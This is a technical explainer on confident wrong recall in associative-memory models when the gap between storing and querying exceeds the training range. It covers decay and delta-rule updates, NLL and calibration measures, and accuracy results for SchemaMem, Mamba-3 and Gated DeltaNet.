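# Confident wrong recall in learned memory systems when the gap between storing and asking is longer than in training

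## Storing pairs, recalling them from a cue, and what the gap is

Associative recall is the retrieval of a piece of information from a cue that earlier appeared alongside it. In machine learning, the cue and the information are usually a key and a value. A neural network reads the pair, then some other material, and should output the value when it meets the key again. The network learns how to store pairs during training, and a memory learned this way can fail where a lookup table would not. If the gaps between storing a pair and meeting its key again were all short in training, the network may recall almost perfectly at those gaps but return wrong values at longer ones. Sometimes it stores the right value but later gives a wrong one a high probability, which is called confident wrong recall.

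*Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) traces the task of recalling a stored item from its cue to associative memories of 1969 and to the network that John Hopfield proposed in 1982. Later researchers tried a synthetic version on several kinds of recurrent network. Language modeling requires the same skill. For example, once a text has introduced Tim Rice, a second "Tim" should make "Rice" likely.

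### The task in miniature

Take this sequence, with letters as keys, digits as values and dots as filler:

A 4 B 3 C 6 · · · · B

The final B is the cue, and the correct output is 3. Older versions of the task had one cue per sequence, at a fixed position, and a vocabulary of fewer than about 50 tokens (a token is one unit of input, such as a word or part of a word). Arora and colleagues found these versions too easy to expose the weaknesses they saw on real text, and introduced multi-query associative recall (MQAR), in which several cues follow the pairs. At every position, the model must check whether the same token occurred earlier and, if so, output the token that came right after that earlier occurrence. For example, after A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2, the cues A, C, F, E, B require the outputs 4, 6, 1, 2, 3.

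Their program for generating such sequences reserves half the vocabulary for keys and half for values, and pairs them at random. It puts the pairs at the start and places each cue at a distance drawn from a power law, so short distances are common and long ones rare, because the distances between repeated word pairs in real text follow a power law too. *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) describes a version in which a single noise token, repeated, fills the remaining positions. Since the pairing changes from one sequence to the next, memorizing pairs during training does not help. The model has to store the pairs it has just read, and it needs to keep more than one because several cues follow.

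### Keeping everything, or compressing it

Attention, the mechanism inside transformer models, keeps every past token. Each token i leaves behind a key vector kᵢ and a value vector vᵢ, which are lists of numbers that the network computes from the token. A cue produces a query vector q. The layer compares q with every stored key by taking the dot product q·kᵢ, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and then forms a weighted average of the values:

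o = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ)

Attention computes its weights with the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to one and exaggerates the differences between them. If the matching key scores 8 and a hundred other tokens score 0, the match receives 97% of the weight. With ten thousand others, it receives 23%. So attention too can spread its weight away from the match, although the stored pair stays intact. The drawback of keeping every pair is that the store grows with every token.

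A fixed-state recurrent model has no such store. It compresses everything it has read into a state of constant size, typically a matrix S, and the read is a multiplication of that matrix by the query vector, o = Sq. The simplest way to write a pair is the outer product, a matrix made by multiplying every entry of the value vector by every entry of the key vector:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

This adds the new pair to everything already in the matrix. (In the sequence above, the key A and the value 4 are separate tokens. Lindqvist and Orvieto use a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it, so that a single layer can join them.) Multiplying out the read gives Σᵢ vᵢ(kᵢ·q), which is the attention formula without the softmax. When the cue's vector equals one stored key of length one and is at right angles to all the others, the read returns exactly the right value. Any other key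 that overlaps with the cue adds a portion of its own value to the result, which is called interference. Interference is unavoidable once the matrix stores more than d keys, because a space of d dimensions has only d directions at right angles to one another.

The decay gate shrinks the old state before each write:

Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ, with αₜ between 0 and 1

Old pairs fade and make room for new ones. Mamba-2, a widely used recurrent architecture, works this way. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) expands the recurrence to show that, by the time the cue arrives, a pair has been multiplied by every α that came after it. An α slightly below 1 therefore weakens a pair greatly over a long gap. With α fixed at 0.999, a pair keeps 68% of its strength after 384 steps and 21% after 1,536. With α at 0.99, it keeps 2% after 384 steps and about 0.00002% after 1,536.

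Decay does not look at what the memory already holds for a key, a limitation that *One Token, Many Lessons* (2026) points out in comparing it with the delta rule. The delta rule first reads the state with the incoming key and then writes only the difference between the new value and what came back:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ, with βₜ between 0 and 1

*Gated Slot Attention-2* (2026) calls the term in brackets the value-prediction error. With β = 1 and a key of unit length, reading with the same key immediately after the write returns exactly the new value, regardless of what was stored there before. DeltaNet uses only this rule. Gated DeltaNet, which Yang and colleagues propose, also multiplies the old state by αₜ, so it has both mechanisms.

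Filler can interfere with recall in all of these models, because every token can cause a write. Suppose that the filler token's key overlaps with the key of B by only 0.01, and that nothing in training has made its value vector small. Under the plain outer product, 384 copies of the filler add 3.84 times the filler's value to the read for B, which contains the correct value only once. Under the delta rule, they add only about 0.01 times the filler's value, because once the state returns that value for the filler's key, the error is zero and further copies change nothing. Varied filler causes more interference under the delta rule, because each new token brings a new error to correct. Two experiments with the same gap can therefore cause quite different amounts of interference.

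### Four changes that experiments often mix

The gap is the number of steps or tokens between storing a pair and asking for it. Arora and colleagues count from the key to its repetition and call this the interaction distance; others count only the filler in between. Three other properties of a sequence tend to change with the gap, and each can cause errors separately. The table varies them one at a time. The correct value for every cue is 3, and the gap runs from the key to the cue.

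| What changes | Sequence, ending in the cue | Length | Gap | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | · · · · A 4 B 3 C 6 B | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Only the gap | A 4 B 3 C 6 · · · · B | 11 | 8 | 3 |
| Only the length | · · · · · · · · A 4 B 3 C 6 B | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Only the load | · · D 1 A 4 B 3 C 6 B | 11 | 4 | 4 |
| Only the key's novelty | · · · · A 4 Z 3 C 6 Z (Z never a key in training) | 11 | 4 | 3 |

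The second row contains the same tokens as the first, with the filler moved from before the pairs to after them. A single attention layer without position information would compute the same weights for both rows. In a decaying recurrent state, the pairs would be weaker in the second row because they have faded for four more steps. Adding tokens before the pairs adds competing terms to the attention sum but doesn't make the pairs stored in a recurrent state decay any further before the cue.

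Researchers have built both controls at a larger scale. *BioMem* (2026), which evaluates memory systems for biomedical language-model agents, moves irrelevant conversation sessions to place the evidence nearer to the question or further from it, without changing the set of sessions or the total length. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) includes a test that lengthens the input but keeps the evidence immediately before the question. Most work on recurrent memory uses less strict controls. *MDN* (2026), for instance, trains on sequences of up to 256 tokens with 4 to 64 pairs and tests on up to about 2,000 tokens. Length and gap can grow together in such a design, so either could cause a drop in accuracy.

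In *SchemaMem*, Goo, Yun and Jung (2026) come close to changing only the gap between storing and asking. Their model writes values to numbered addresses, and a delay of D adds D queries to unwritten addresses before the final questions. The number of written values and the set of addresses stay the same as D grows. They note that the sequence does get longer, but by a smaller factor than the delay.

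Load, the number of pairs the memory must hold at once, has a hard limit in a fixed-state model. Zhan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) derive this limit in *Overcoming Long-Context Limitations of State-Space Models via Context-Dependent Sparse Attention*, for a task that includes plain recall as its simplest case. A state with b bits can take 2ᵇ forms, and n pairs, each with one of V equally likely values, can occur in Vⁿ combinations, so perfect recall requires b ≥ n log₂V. For 64 pairs and 4,096 values, that is 768 bits. The inequality doesn't include the gap or the sequence length. By this measure, a state that holds 64 pairs at a short gap is also large enough at a long one. If recall fails at the long gap, the cause must be something other than a lack of room for those pairs, such as decay, interference from what came in between, or a read that no longer fits the state. However, if the model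 also stores the filler, its load grows with the gap.

Recall can also fail because a key is unfamiliar. A model learns its key vectors in training, so a token that never served as a key may not have a vector distinct from the others. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) mentions converted language models that solved recall for the tokens used in training but fell to chance accuracy on held-out tokens. An experiment on gaps should therefore draw its test keys from the same set as its training keys.

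### From the read to a probability

The training range is the set of gaps that occurred during training. Gaps near its upper end may have occurred only a few times, for example when cue distances follow a power law.

After the read, the network computes one score zᵢ for each possible value, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Confidence is the largest of these probabilities. With ten digits as possible values, a score of 5 for one digit and 0 for the other nine gives a confidence of 0.94, while ten equal scores give 0.1. Confidence depends only on the differences between scores, not on whether the top digit is correct, so a score of 5 on a wrong digit also gives 0.94. There is no option for "not in memory" unless the designer adds one, since the ten probabilities must add up to one.

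Chance level is the accuracy of guessing with no memory of the pair, which is 1/V for V equally likely values. Boesch and Wee give 1/26, or about 0.038, for one of their tasks. They warn that a model may remember which values appeared but not which key each belonged to, and that picking one of those values at random scores about 0.068 in the same task. In the miniature sequence, a blind guess is right one time in ten, and a guess among 4, 3 and 6 is right one time in three. Accuracy somewhat above 1/V is therefore weak evidence that the model remembers the pairs.

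A faded memory can still produce a confident answer, depending on the layers after the read. Suppose that at a long gap the correct value 3 contributes 0.02 to the read and a later write, through a slight overlap of keys, contributes 0.1 of the value 7. Suppose also that the two value vectors have length one and are at right angles, and that the network multiplies each contribution by 5 to get a score. The digit 7 then has a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.15, so the answer is wrong but has low confidence. However, Lindqvist and Orvieto, and Yang and colleagues, both normalise the read, rescaling it to a standard size before passing it on. If that size is a length of one, the score for 7 becomes 4.9 and its probability 0.93, because rescaling removes the small size that distinguished a faded memory from a fresh one. This example uses a single simplified layer, and real networks have further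 layers that could restore the difference or increase it, but it shows that decay alone does not guarantee low confidence.

Ordinary training also does not determine whether confidence falls or stays the same at gaps longer than those in training. The training procedure raises the probability of the correct value on the questions in the training set, and it has no other information about how confident the network should be. If recall is possible at every gap in that set, more confidence in the retrieved value almost always lowers the training error, so the network never meets a case in which spreading its probability over several values would help. *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (Buitrago Ruiz and Gu, 2025) makes the general argument. A recurrent model's output is a function of the current input and the state, and training shapes that function only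 on the states that arise within the training length. Past that length, the state may drift into regions that training never covered, where good performance is not guaranteed. The paper's argument is about predictive performance, but the same function computes confidence, which is just as unconstrained in those regions.

However, if recall sometimes fails within the training range, training pushes the network to lower its confidence in those cases, and the network may learn a signal of unreliability that carries over to longer gaps. A model with near-perfect recall in training has few errors from which to learn such a signal.

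At a gap beyond the training range, the cue B can lead to three outcomes. In correct recall, the model returns 3. In an unsure answer, the model spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits, or perhaps over the three that occurred, and the top choice means little. In confident wrong recall, the model puts, say, 0.93 on 6, which belongs to C, or on 7, which belongs to no stored pair. Over many cues, a model that always spreads its probability evenly over the ten digits and breaks ties at random will have an accuracy of about one in ten, and so will a model that always puts 0.93 on a digit unrelated to the stored one.

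## How negative log-likelihood separates a confident wrong answer from a guess

Counting right and wrong answers cannot distinguish an unsure model from a confidently wrong one, but the probability that each model gave to the correct value can. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over n questions:

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the model's probability for the correct value of question i, and NLL is in nats. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 nats, 0.5 gives 0.69, 0.1 gives 2.30 and 0.01 gives 4.61. Each further division of the probability by ten adds 2.30 nats, with no upper limit. Papers on language models often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the NLL.

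### Two models that are right equally often

In a recall task with 64 equally likely values, two models that have both lost the stored pair are each right 1 time in 64. The unsure model gives every value a probability of 1/64, so its NLL is ln 64 = 4.16 nats whichever value is correct, which is the uniform baseline.

The confident model puts 0.99 on a single value and spreads the remaining 0.01 evenly over the other 63, which leaves about 0.00016 for each. A question costs it 0.01 nats when its top value is correct and 8.75 nats when it is not. The average is

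(1/64) × 0.01 + (63/64) × 8.75 = 8.61 nats

Both models have an accuracy of 1.6%, and a longer test would not separate them. Their NLLs differ by 4.45 nats.

### Entropy, calibration error and the Brier score

Output entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the V values:

H = −Σⱼ pⱼ ln pⱼ

Entropy is 0 when one value has all the probability and ln V when the probability is spread evenly over all V values. Like confidence, it does not depend on the correct answer. It can therefore be computed in use, when nobody knows the correct answer, but it is not enough on its own to tell whether an answer is wrong. The confident model above has an entropy of 0.10 nats, and so does a model that puts 0.99 on its top value and is right 99% of the time.

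Large language models make low-entropy errors on factual questions, which they answer from training rather than from a recently stored pair. *HACK* (2025) examined wrong answers from models that had the knowledge to answer correctly, and found that between 9% and 43% came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found such errors with both high answer probability and low semantic entropy, which is entropy over the meanings of several sampled answers. The problem may grow as models improve. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) argues that once models openly decline the questions they are unsure about, most of the remaining errors are confident ones, which uncertainty signals are least able to detect.

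Measuring calibration requires the correct answers. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a model perfectly calibrated if, for example, 80 of every 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates the departure from this ideal. It sorts the n answers into bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and mean confidence in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin Bₘ by its number of answers:

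ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ|/n) · |accuracy(Bₘ) − confidence(Bₘ)|

The Brier score for one question is Σⱼ (pⱼ − yⱼ)², where yⱼ is 1 for the correct value and 0 for every other. It lies between 0 and 2, though some papers also divide by V. The table gives all these measures for five imaginary models with V = 64. Each model's confidence is the same on every question, and the rest of its probability is spread evenly over the other values.

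| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Entropy | ECE | Brier | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good recall | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| No recall, unsure | 0.016 | 0.016 | 4.16 | 0 | 0.98 | 4.16 |
| No recall, confident | 0.016 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 1.95 | 8.61 |
| Some recall, calibrated | 0.25 | 0.25 | 3.67 | 0 | 0.93 | 3.67 |
| Some recall, confident | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.70 | 1.43 | 5.37 |

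In the three calibrated rows, entropy equals NLL. Similarly, for whole texts, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) state in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* that an accurate language model's NLL should be close to the entropy rate of the text it generates. In a recall test, an average NLL far above the average entropy is a sign of overconfidence. A match is weaker evidence of calibration, since overconfidence on some questions can cancel underconfidence on others.

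### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a set of probabilities and the actual outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster can never expect a better score by reporting anything other than the probabilities she believes, and strictly proper if she expects a worse score from every other report.

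Suppose there are only two possible values, and a model's top answer is right 70% of the time. If the model assigns that answer a confidence of c, its expected NLL is −0.7 ln c − 0.3 ln(1 − c). The minimum is 0.61 nats, at c = 0.7. The expected NLL rises to 0.69 nats at c = 0.5 and 1.39 at c = 0.99. The Brier score also has its only minimum at 0.7, so both rules are strictly proper. Accuracy is 70% for every c above 0.5, so it is proper but not strictly proper, and it does not favor 0.7 over 0.99.

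Reporting the average probability of the correct value, without the logarithm, can make an overconfident model look better than a calibrated one. In this example, the average equals 0.7c + 0.3(1 − c), which is 0.58 for the calibrated model and rises to 0.70 at c = 1. Gneiting and Raftery call this the linear score and show that it is improper, because it encourages forecasters to exaggerate the probability of the most likely outcomes.

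*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) points out that ECE and entropy are not proper scoring rules. A model can reach an ECE of 0 by ignoring the question and always reporting how common each value is overall, as the unsure model without any recall does in the table.

For a confident error, lowering the probability of the correct value from one in a thousand to one in a million raises NLL by 6.9 nats but hardly changes the Brier score, which never exceeds 2. NLL depends only on the probability of the correct value, not on how the model divides the rest. It is also practical for recall experiments because the training program usually computes it already.

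### How much of the NLL is misplaced confidence

A high NLL can come from forgetting or from misplaced confidence, and for a simple model the two parts can be calculated separately. Let the model have accuracy a, always put probability c on its top value, and spread the remaining 1 − c evenly over the other V − 1 values. A right answer costs −ln c. A wrong one costs −ln[(1 − c)/(V − 1)], which equals −ln(1 − c) + ln(V − 1). Weighting the two costs by how often they occur gives

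NLL = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c) + (1 − a) ln(V − 1)

The next step uses two standard quantities for an event with two outcomes, here right and wrong. The first is the entropy of the accuracy itself, and the second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far c is from a:

H(a) = −a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a)

KL(a‖c) = a ln(a/c) + (1 − a) ln[(1 − a)/(1 − c)]

In their sum, the terms with ln a and ln(1 − a) cancel, leaving −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c). Therefore

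NLL = H(a) + (1 − a) ln(V − 1) + KL(a‖c)

H(a) is the loss from not knowing whether the top value is right. The middle term is the loss from not knowing which other value is correct when the top one is wrong. Neither depends on the confidence c. KL(a‖c) is the loss from miscalibration, and it is zero only when c = a.

For the confident model without recall, a is 1/64, so the first two terms add up to ln 64. Its NLL of 8.61 nats therefore consists of 4.16 from having no memory and 4.45 from misplaced confidence. The model with some recall has a = 0.25 and c = 0.95, which gives an NLL of 0.56 + 3.11 + 1.70 = 5.37 nats. This is above the uniform baseline of 4.16, even though the model's accuracy is 16 times chance. Lowering its confidence to 0.25 would remove the last term and reduce the NLL to 3.67 without changing any of its answers.

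The same formula gives the accuracy a model needs for its NLL to fall below the uniform baseline. With V = 64, this is 42% at a confidence of 0.95, 53% at 0.99 and 62% at 0.999. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) analyses the case V = 2, where the middle term disappears, and finds that the accuracy required to justify a rise in confidence approaches 100% as confidence approaches 1.

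Real models' confidence varies from question to question. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits any proper loss into a calibration error and a refinement error, which remains even after perfect recalibration. Refinement error is lower when a model's confidence separates the questions it can answer from those it cannot. Suppose that a model remembers half of its pairs perfectly, answers those with near certainty, and spreads its probability evenly on the rest. Its accuracy is 0.51 and its NLL is 2.08. A model with the same accuracy that reports 0.51 confidence on every question has an NLL of 2.73. Both are calibrated, but only the first model's confidence helps in deciding which answers to trust.

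### Reading an NLL above or below the baseline

An NLL above ln V, on enough questions to rule out chance, shows that the model is miscalibrated. If its probabilities were all correct, its expected NLL would equal its average entropy, and entropy cannot exceed ln V.

However, a model can also have a high NLL because it misplaces probability on a value other than its top one. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) distinguishes full calibration, in which all the probabilities match the frequencies, from top-label calibration, which concerns only the top answer and is what ECE measures. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time with a confidence of 0.6, puts nearly all the remaining 0.4 on a second value that is never correct, and gives each of the other values a probability of one in a billion. Its ECE is 0, but its NLL is about 8.6 nats, almost the same as the confident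 model's. Mean confidence distinguishes the two, since it is 0.6 for this model and 0.99 for the confident one.

A model can be poorly calibrated and still have an NLL below ln V. With an accuracy of 0.25 and a confidence of 0.70, the formula gives 4.10 nats, just under the baseline, although the confidence is nearly three times the accuracy. The low loss on correct answers offsets the high loss on confident wrong ones.

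The uniform baseline can also be too easy to beat, because a model can do so by remembering the values but not their keys. Boesch and Wee therefore also compare accuracy with 1/K, where K is the number of stored pairs. If the K values are all different, spreading probability evenly over them gives an NLL of ln K, or 2.77 nats for 16 pairs. An NLL of 3.5 nats would then be better than the uniform baseline of ln 64, or 4.16 nats, but worse than that of a model that remembered only the values. Boesch and Wee also test for this kind of memory directly by reassigning the values to different keys and counting how often the model still gives the original value. The models did so about as often as they would by guessing, because they returned the newly assigned value, as a model that had stored the pairing would.

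A few extreme errors can dominate the mean NLL. If a system gives the correct value a probability of 0.99 on 990 questions and one in a billion on the other 10, the mean NLL is 0.22 nats, and those 10 questions account for 95% of it. A probability that the computer rounds to zero makes the NLL infinite. Programs often prevent this by setting a minimum probability, and the choice of minimum then affects the mean.

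NLL can also get worse while accuracy improves. Guo and colleagues trained an image classifier on 100 categories, and its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its test NLL got worse. Veličković and colleagues found a larger conflict on inputs longer than those in training. They trained a Transformer to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contained an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of the trained lengths, copies with lower NLL were generally more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between NLL and accuracy. On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, so copies with higher NLL were generally more accurate. The most accurate copy had one of the worst NLLs on these strings and one of the lowest entropies, so it was confident and its errors added heavily to its NLL. This task requires counting, not recall, but the result suggests that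 choosing a model for long gaps by NLL alone is risky.

A falling training loss does not necessarily mean that a model has learned to recall. Two of the models in *Constant-Memory Recall* (2026) stayed near chance accuracy on 32 pairings while their training loss fell. This can happen if, for example, a model starts by giving confident random answers and learns to spread its probability evenly.

### How an average over all tokens hides failed recall

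Language models predict every token, and few tokens require recall from far back. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a recall question, and the model goes from answering correctly to answering wrongly with high confidence, which adds 8 nats to the NLL of that token. The average NLL rises by 0.008 nats, and perplexity rises by 0.8%, for instance from 11.00 to 11.09. A reader would easily overlook this change.

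Arora and colleagues measured this dilution on real text. They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of consecutive tokens that had already occurred in the same text but was rare in training. These made up 6.4% of all tokens. On them, an attention model with 125 million parameters had an NLL of 0.77 nats, while Hyena, a somewhat larger model built from convolutions, had 1.61. On the other tokens, the two models had almost the same NLL, 2.52 and 2.51. Averaged over all tokens, the NLLs were 2.40 and 2.45, so the difference was only 0.05 nats, compared with 0.84 on recall tokens. Across the models they compared with attention, recall tokens accounted for 82% of the difference on average. They measured NLL here, not accuracy or confidence, so these figures do not show whether Hyena gave confident wrong answers or was only less sure of the right ones.

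Veličković and colleagues show that averaging can dilute the NLL from one error without limit. In their copying task, one string is all zeros and another is zeros with a single 1 at the end. They tested Gemma 3 4B, Google's language model, and a small Transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits. As the strings grew longer, the probability of copying the 1 correctly collapsed, but the average NLLs of the two strings grew closer. They also prove that if a Transformer of a common type copies one endless string with complete certainty, there are other strings that it copies wrongly while its average NLL on them approaches zero. The proof relies on properties of Transformers and does not cover fixed-state recurrent models, but its last step, dividing the NLL from one error by the length of the string, applies to any model.

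The remedy is to average over only the relevant tokens. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, attribute perplexity's poor record on long texts to averaging over all tokens. They propose LongPPL, which uses a reference model to find tokens that are much easier to predict from the full text than from a short piece of it. But extreme errors affect the average more when it covers few tokens. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) reports that LongPPL was often unstable on texts with fewer than 10 such tokens and sometimes jumped to extremely large values, so the researchers excluded those texts.

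*Just read twice* (2024) comes closest to what a study of gaps needs. It computes perplexity on recall tokens only and plots it against the distance between the two occurrences of the word pair. (Perplexity by position in the text, a more common plot, mixes recall tokens with all the others.)

### What to measure at each gap

To detect confident wrong recall, an experiment should report the accuracy, the mean confidence, the NLL on answer tokens only, the uniform baseline and a reliability diagram for each gap. Most of these measures need no new experiment, since the model already produces the probabilities. The following figures are invented and assume a model with V = 64 and training gaps of up to 384. The last column uses the formula above with c = a.

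| Gap | Accuracy | Mean confidence | NLL | Uniform baseline | NLL if confidence matched accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 384 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 4.16 | 0.10 |
| 768 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 3.08 | 4.16 | 2.33 |
| 1,536 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 5.37 | 4.16 | 3.67 |

The NLL rises by 5.27 nats from the shortest gap to the longest. Lost recall accounts for 3.57 nats of this increase and misplaced confidence for the other 1.70. At a gap of 768, the NLL is still well below the baseline, and only comparing accuracy with confidence reveals the problem. In practice, confidence varies between questions, so the calculation is more accurate within each confidence bin.

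A reliability diagram groups answers into bins by confidence and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin contains, so it needs a histogram of confidence beside it. Confident wrong recall appears as many answers in the high-confidence bins, with accuracy far below the diagonal. If the model instead loses confidence as it forgets, its answers move to the low-confidence bins as the gap grows.

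Computing the ECE over all gaps together can completely hide the failure at long gaps. Suppose a model answers every question with a confidence of 0.95, and is right on the 95% of questions with short gaps and wrong on the 5% with long gaps. Overall accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.95, so the ECE is 0. For the long-gap questions alone, it is 0.95. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (2026) makes the general point that calibration depends on the information taken into account, which here is the gap.

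The questions should also stay the same from gap to gap. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations mix the forecaster's skill with the set's difficulty. Several training runs are also necessary, because testing one trained model, even on 4,096 questions as in *Constant-Memory Recall*, reveals little about how the next run would turn out.

The baseline has to fit the form of the answer. A language model gives some probability to tokens outside the V values. To compare its NLL with ln V, one can rescale the probabilities of the V values to add up to one, and separately report the total probability of the other tokens. Goo and colleagues, who report accuracy at gaps from 96 to 1,536, have their models predict each value as three to five separate bits. The probability of a value is then the product of its bits' probabilities, its NLL is the sum of the bits' NLLs,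 and the uniform baseline is 0.69 nats per bit. If a model gives each of five bits a probability of 0.95, its confidence in the whole value is only 0.77.

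## Small recurrent models tested at four times the trained gap

Goo and colleagues trained three kinds of small recurrent model on gaps of up to 384 steps and tested them on gaps of up to 1,536. In one setting, two of the three answered more than 99% of the questions about overwritten values correctly at a gap of 384, but only about 27% at 1,536. The study reports accuracy but not probabilities, NLL or calibration, so the confidence of the wrong answers is unknown. Its appendix contains clues to what the wrong answers were.

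### A small database with default values

Each sequence simulates a database with 8, 16 or 32 addresses, which serve as keys, and 8, 16 or 32 possible values, for nine settings in total. Every input contains an address, a value and a bit that marks it as a write or a query. After a query, the model must output the value currently stored at that address, and an answer counts as correct only if every bit of the value is right.

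An address that has not been written to still has a correct answer, which is its number modulo the number of values. With 16 addresses and 8 values, for example, addresses 5 and 13 both start at 5. The input never supplies these defaults, but they are the same in every sequence, so the model can learn them in training and keep them in its weights. Written values change from sequence to sequence, so the model has to hold them in its state.

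The gap consists of queries to unwritten addresses, for which the answer is always a default. The final queries then cover every address in the database. The gap therefore tests whether the model retains a stored pair while doing other computation, not just while time passes.

Some sequences write to half of the addresses before the gap. Others write to a quarter of them, query everything, and then write to a different quarter, which tests whether new writes damage old pairs. The rest write to half of the addresses and later overwrite half of those. A new value always differs from both the value it replaces and the default, so a model that has lost a write cannot answer correctly by returning the default.

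### Three models of the same size

All three models have three layers, about 55,000 parameters and a state of about 17,000 numbers. Gated DeltaNet combines decay with the delta rule. *Mamba-3* (Lahoti, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds a rotation to the decaying state of Mamba-2, which lets the model track, for example, whether the input so far contains an odd or even number of ones.

SchemaMem, the architecture that Goo and colleagues propose, has no decay. Each layer has 176 memory slots, and each slot combines numbers learned in training with a set of angles that start at zero in every sequence. A write adds to the angles, which wrap around after a full turn. To read, the layer takes a softmax-weighted average over the slots. Even without decay, filler can damage a stored pair, because every input, even a query, can add to the angles.

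Training began with short sequences, and the longest gap grew from 96 to 192 and then to 384. Training stopped once validation accuracy passed a target for every question type in two consecutive checks. The target was 99% for Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet but only 95% for SchemaMem, so the two existing models had to learn the task better within the training range. In some training batches, SchemaMem could attend to the whole sequence instead of relying on its state.

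The researchers trained each model three times per setting, and all 81 networks reached their targets. They then tested each network on 512 sequences of each form at every gap. The test sequences used the same random seed as the validation sequences, so the results at trained gaps do not come from fully separate data.

### Accuracy at a gap of 1,536

With 8 addresses and 8 values, accuracy on overwritten values at a gap of 384 was 99.6% for Mamba-3, 99.7% for Gated DeltaNet and 95.4% for SchemaMem. At a gap of 1,536, it fell to 26.9%, 27.1% and 74.6%, respectively. The table gives the averages at 1,536, in percent, for all nine settings. "Updated" means values that a later write replaced, where the model should return the new value, and "default" means addresses the sequence never wrote to.

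| Addresses | Values | Chance level | Updated: SchemaMem | Updated: Mamba-3 | Updated: Gated DeltaNet | Default: SchemaMem | Default: Mamba-3 | Default: Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 12.5 | 74.6 | 26.9 | 27.1 | 71.3 | 76.0 | 86.5 |
| 8 | 16 | 6.3 | 66.3 | 20.5 | 34.0 | 71.7 | 90.3 | 91.3 |
| 8 | 32 | 3.1 | 65.8 | 13.9 | 20.9 | 64.8 | 54.8 | 96.6 |
| 16 | 8 | 12.5 | 77.7 | 38.7 | 36.4 | 62.8 | 78.7 | 72.0 |
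| 16 | 16 | 6.3 | 75.6 | 20.5 | 42.0 | 62.1 | 62.4 | 70.3 |
| 16 | 32 | 3.1 | 74.0 | 27.7 | 45.1 | 68.9 | 57.7 | 81.1 |
| 32 | 8 | 12.5 | 64.3 | 47.4 | 70.4 | 59.4 | 70.5 | 73.1 |
| 32 | 16 | 6.3 | 64.5 | 23.5 | 75.4 | 59.5 | 57.2 | 90.8 |
| 32 | 32 | 3.1 | 67.4 | 50.1 | 65.8 | 56.9 | 69.0 | 84.7 |

SchemaMem was also the most accurate in all nine settings at recalling older values that it had to retain through writes to other addresses. It scored 66% to 79%, compared with 11% to 35% for Mamba-3 and 22% to 62% for Gated DeltaNet. But on defaults it was less accurate than Gated DeltaNet in all nine settings and less accurate than Mamba-3 in six. It was also less accurate than Gated DeltaNet on updated values in two of the settings with 32 addresses.

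The decline can be abrupt. With 8 addresses and 16 values, Gated DeltaNet still recalled 95% of updated values correctly at a gap of 768, twice the longest trained gap, compared with 86% for SchemaMem. At a gap of 1,536, Gated DeltaNet's accuracy fell to 34%.

A lack of storage capacity does not explain these failures. Sixteen pairs with 32 possible values carry 80 bits, and the state has about 17,000 numbers. Gated DeltaNet's accuracy on updated values even rose from 21–34% to 66–75% when the load quadrupled from 8 to 32 addresses.

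Longer training may account for part of that rise, because training stopped at a target accuracy and runs with larger databases took longer to reach it. The six Gated DeltaNet runs that needed at least 10,000 training steps averaged 73% on updated values at the longest gap, while the nine that needed fewer than 5,000 averaged 25%. Five of those six had 32 addresses, so the effects of training length and database size are hard to separate. Scores also rose with training length among the three runs with 16 addresses and 8 values, which took 11,000, 5,250 and 3,750 steps and scored 79%, 29% and 0.9%. But there were exceptions, such as the runs with 32 addresses and 32 values, where the shortest run scored highest.

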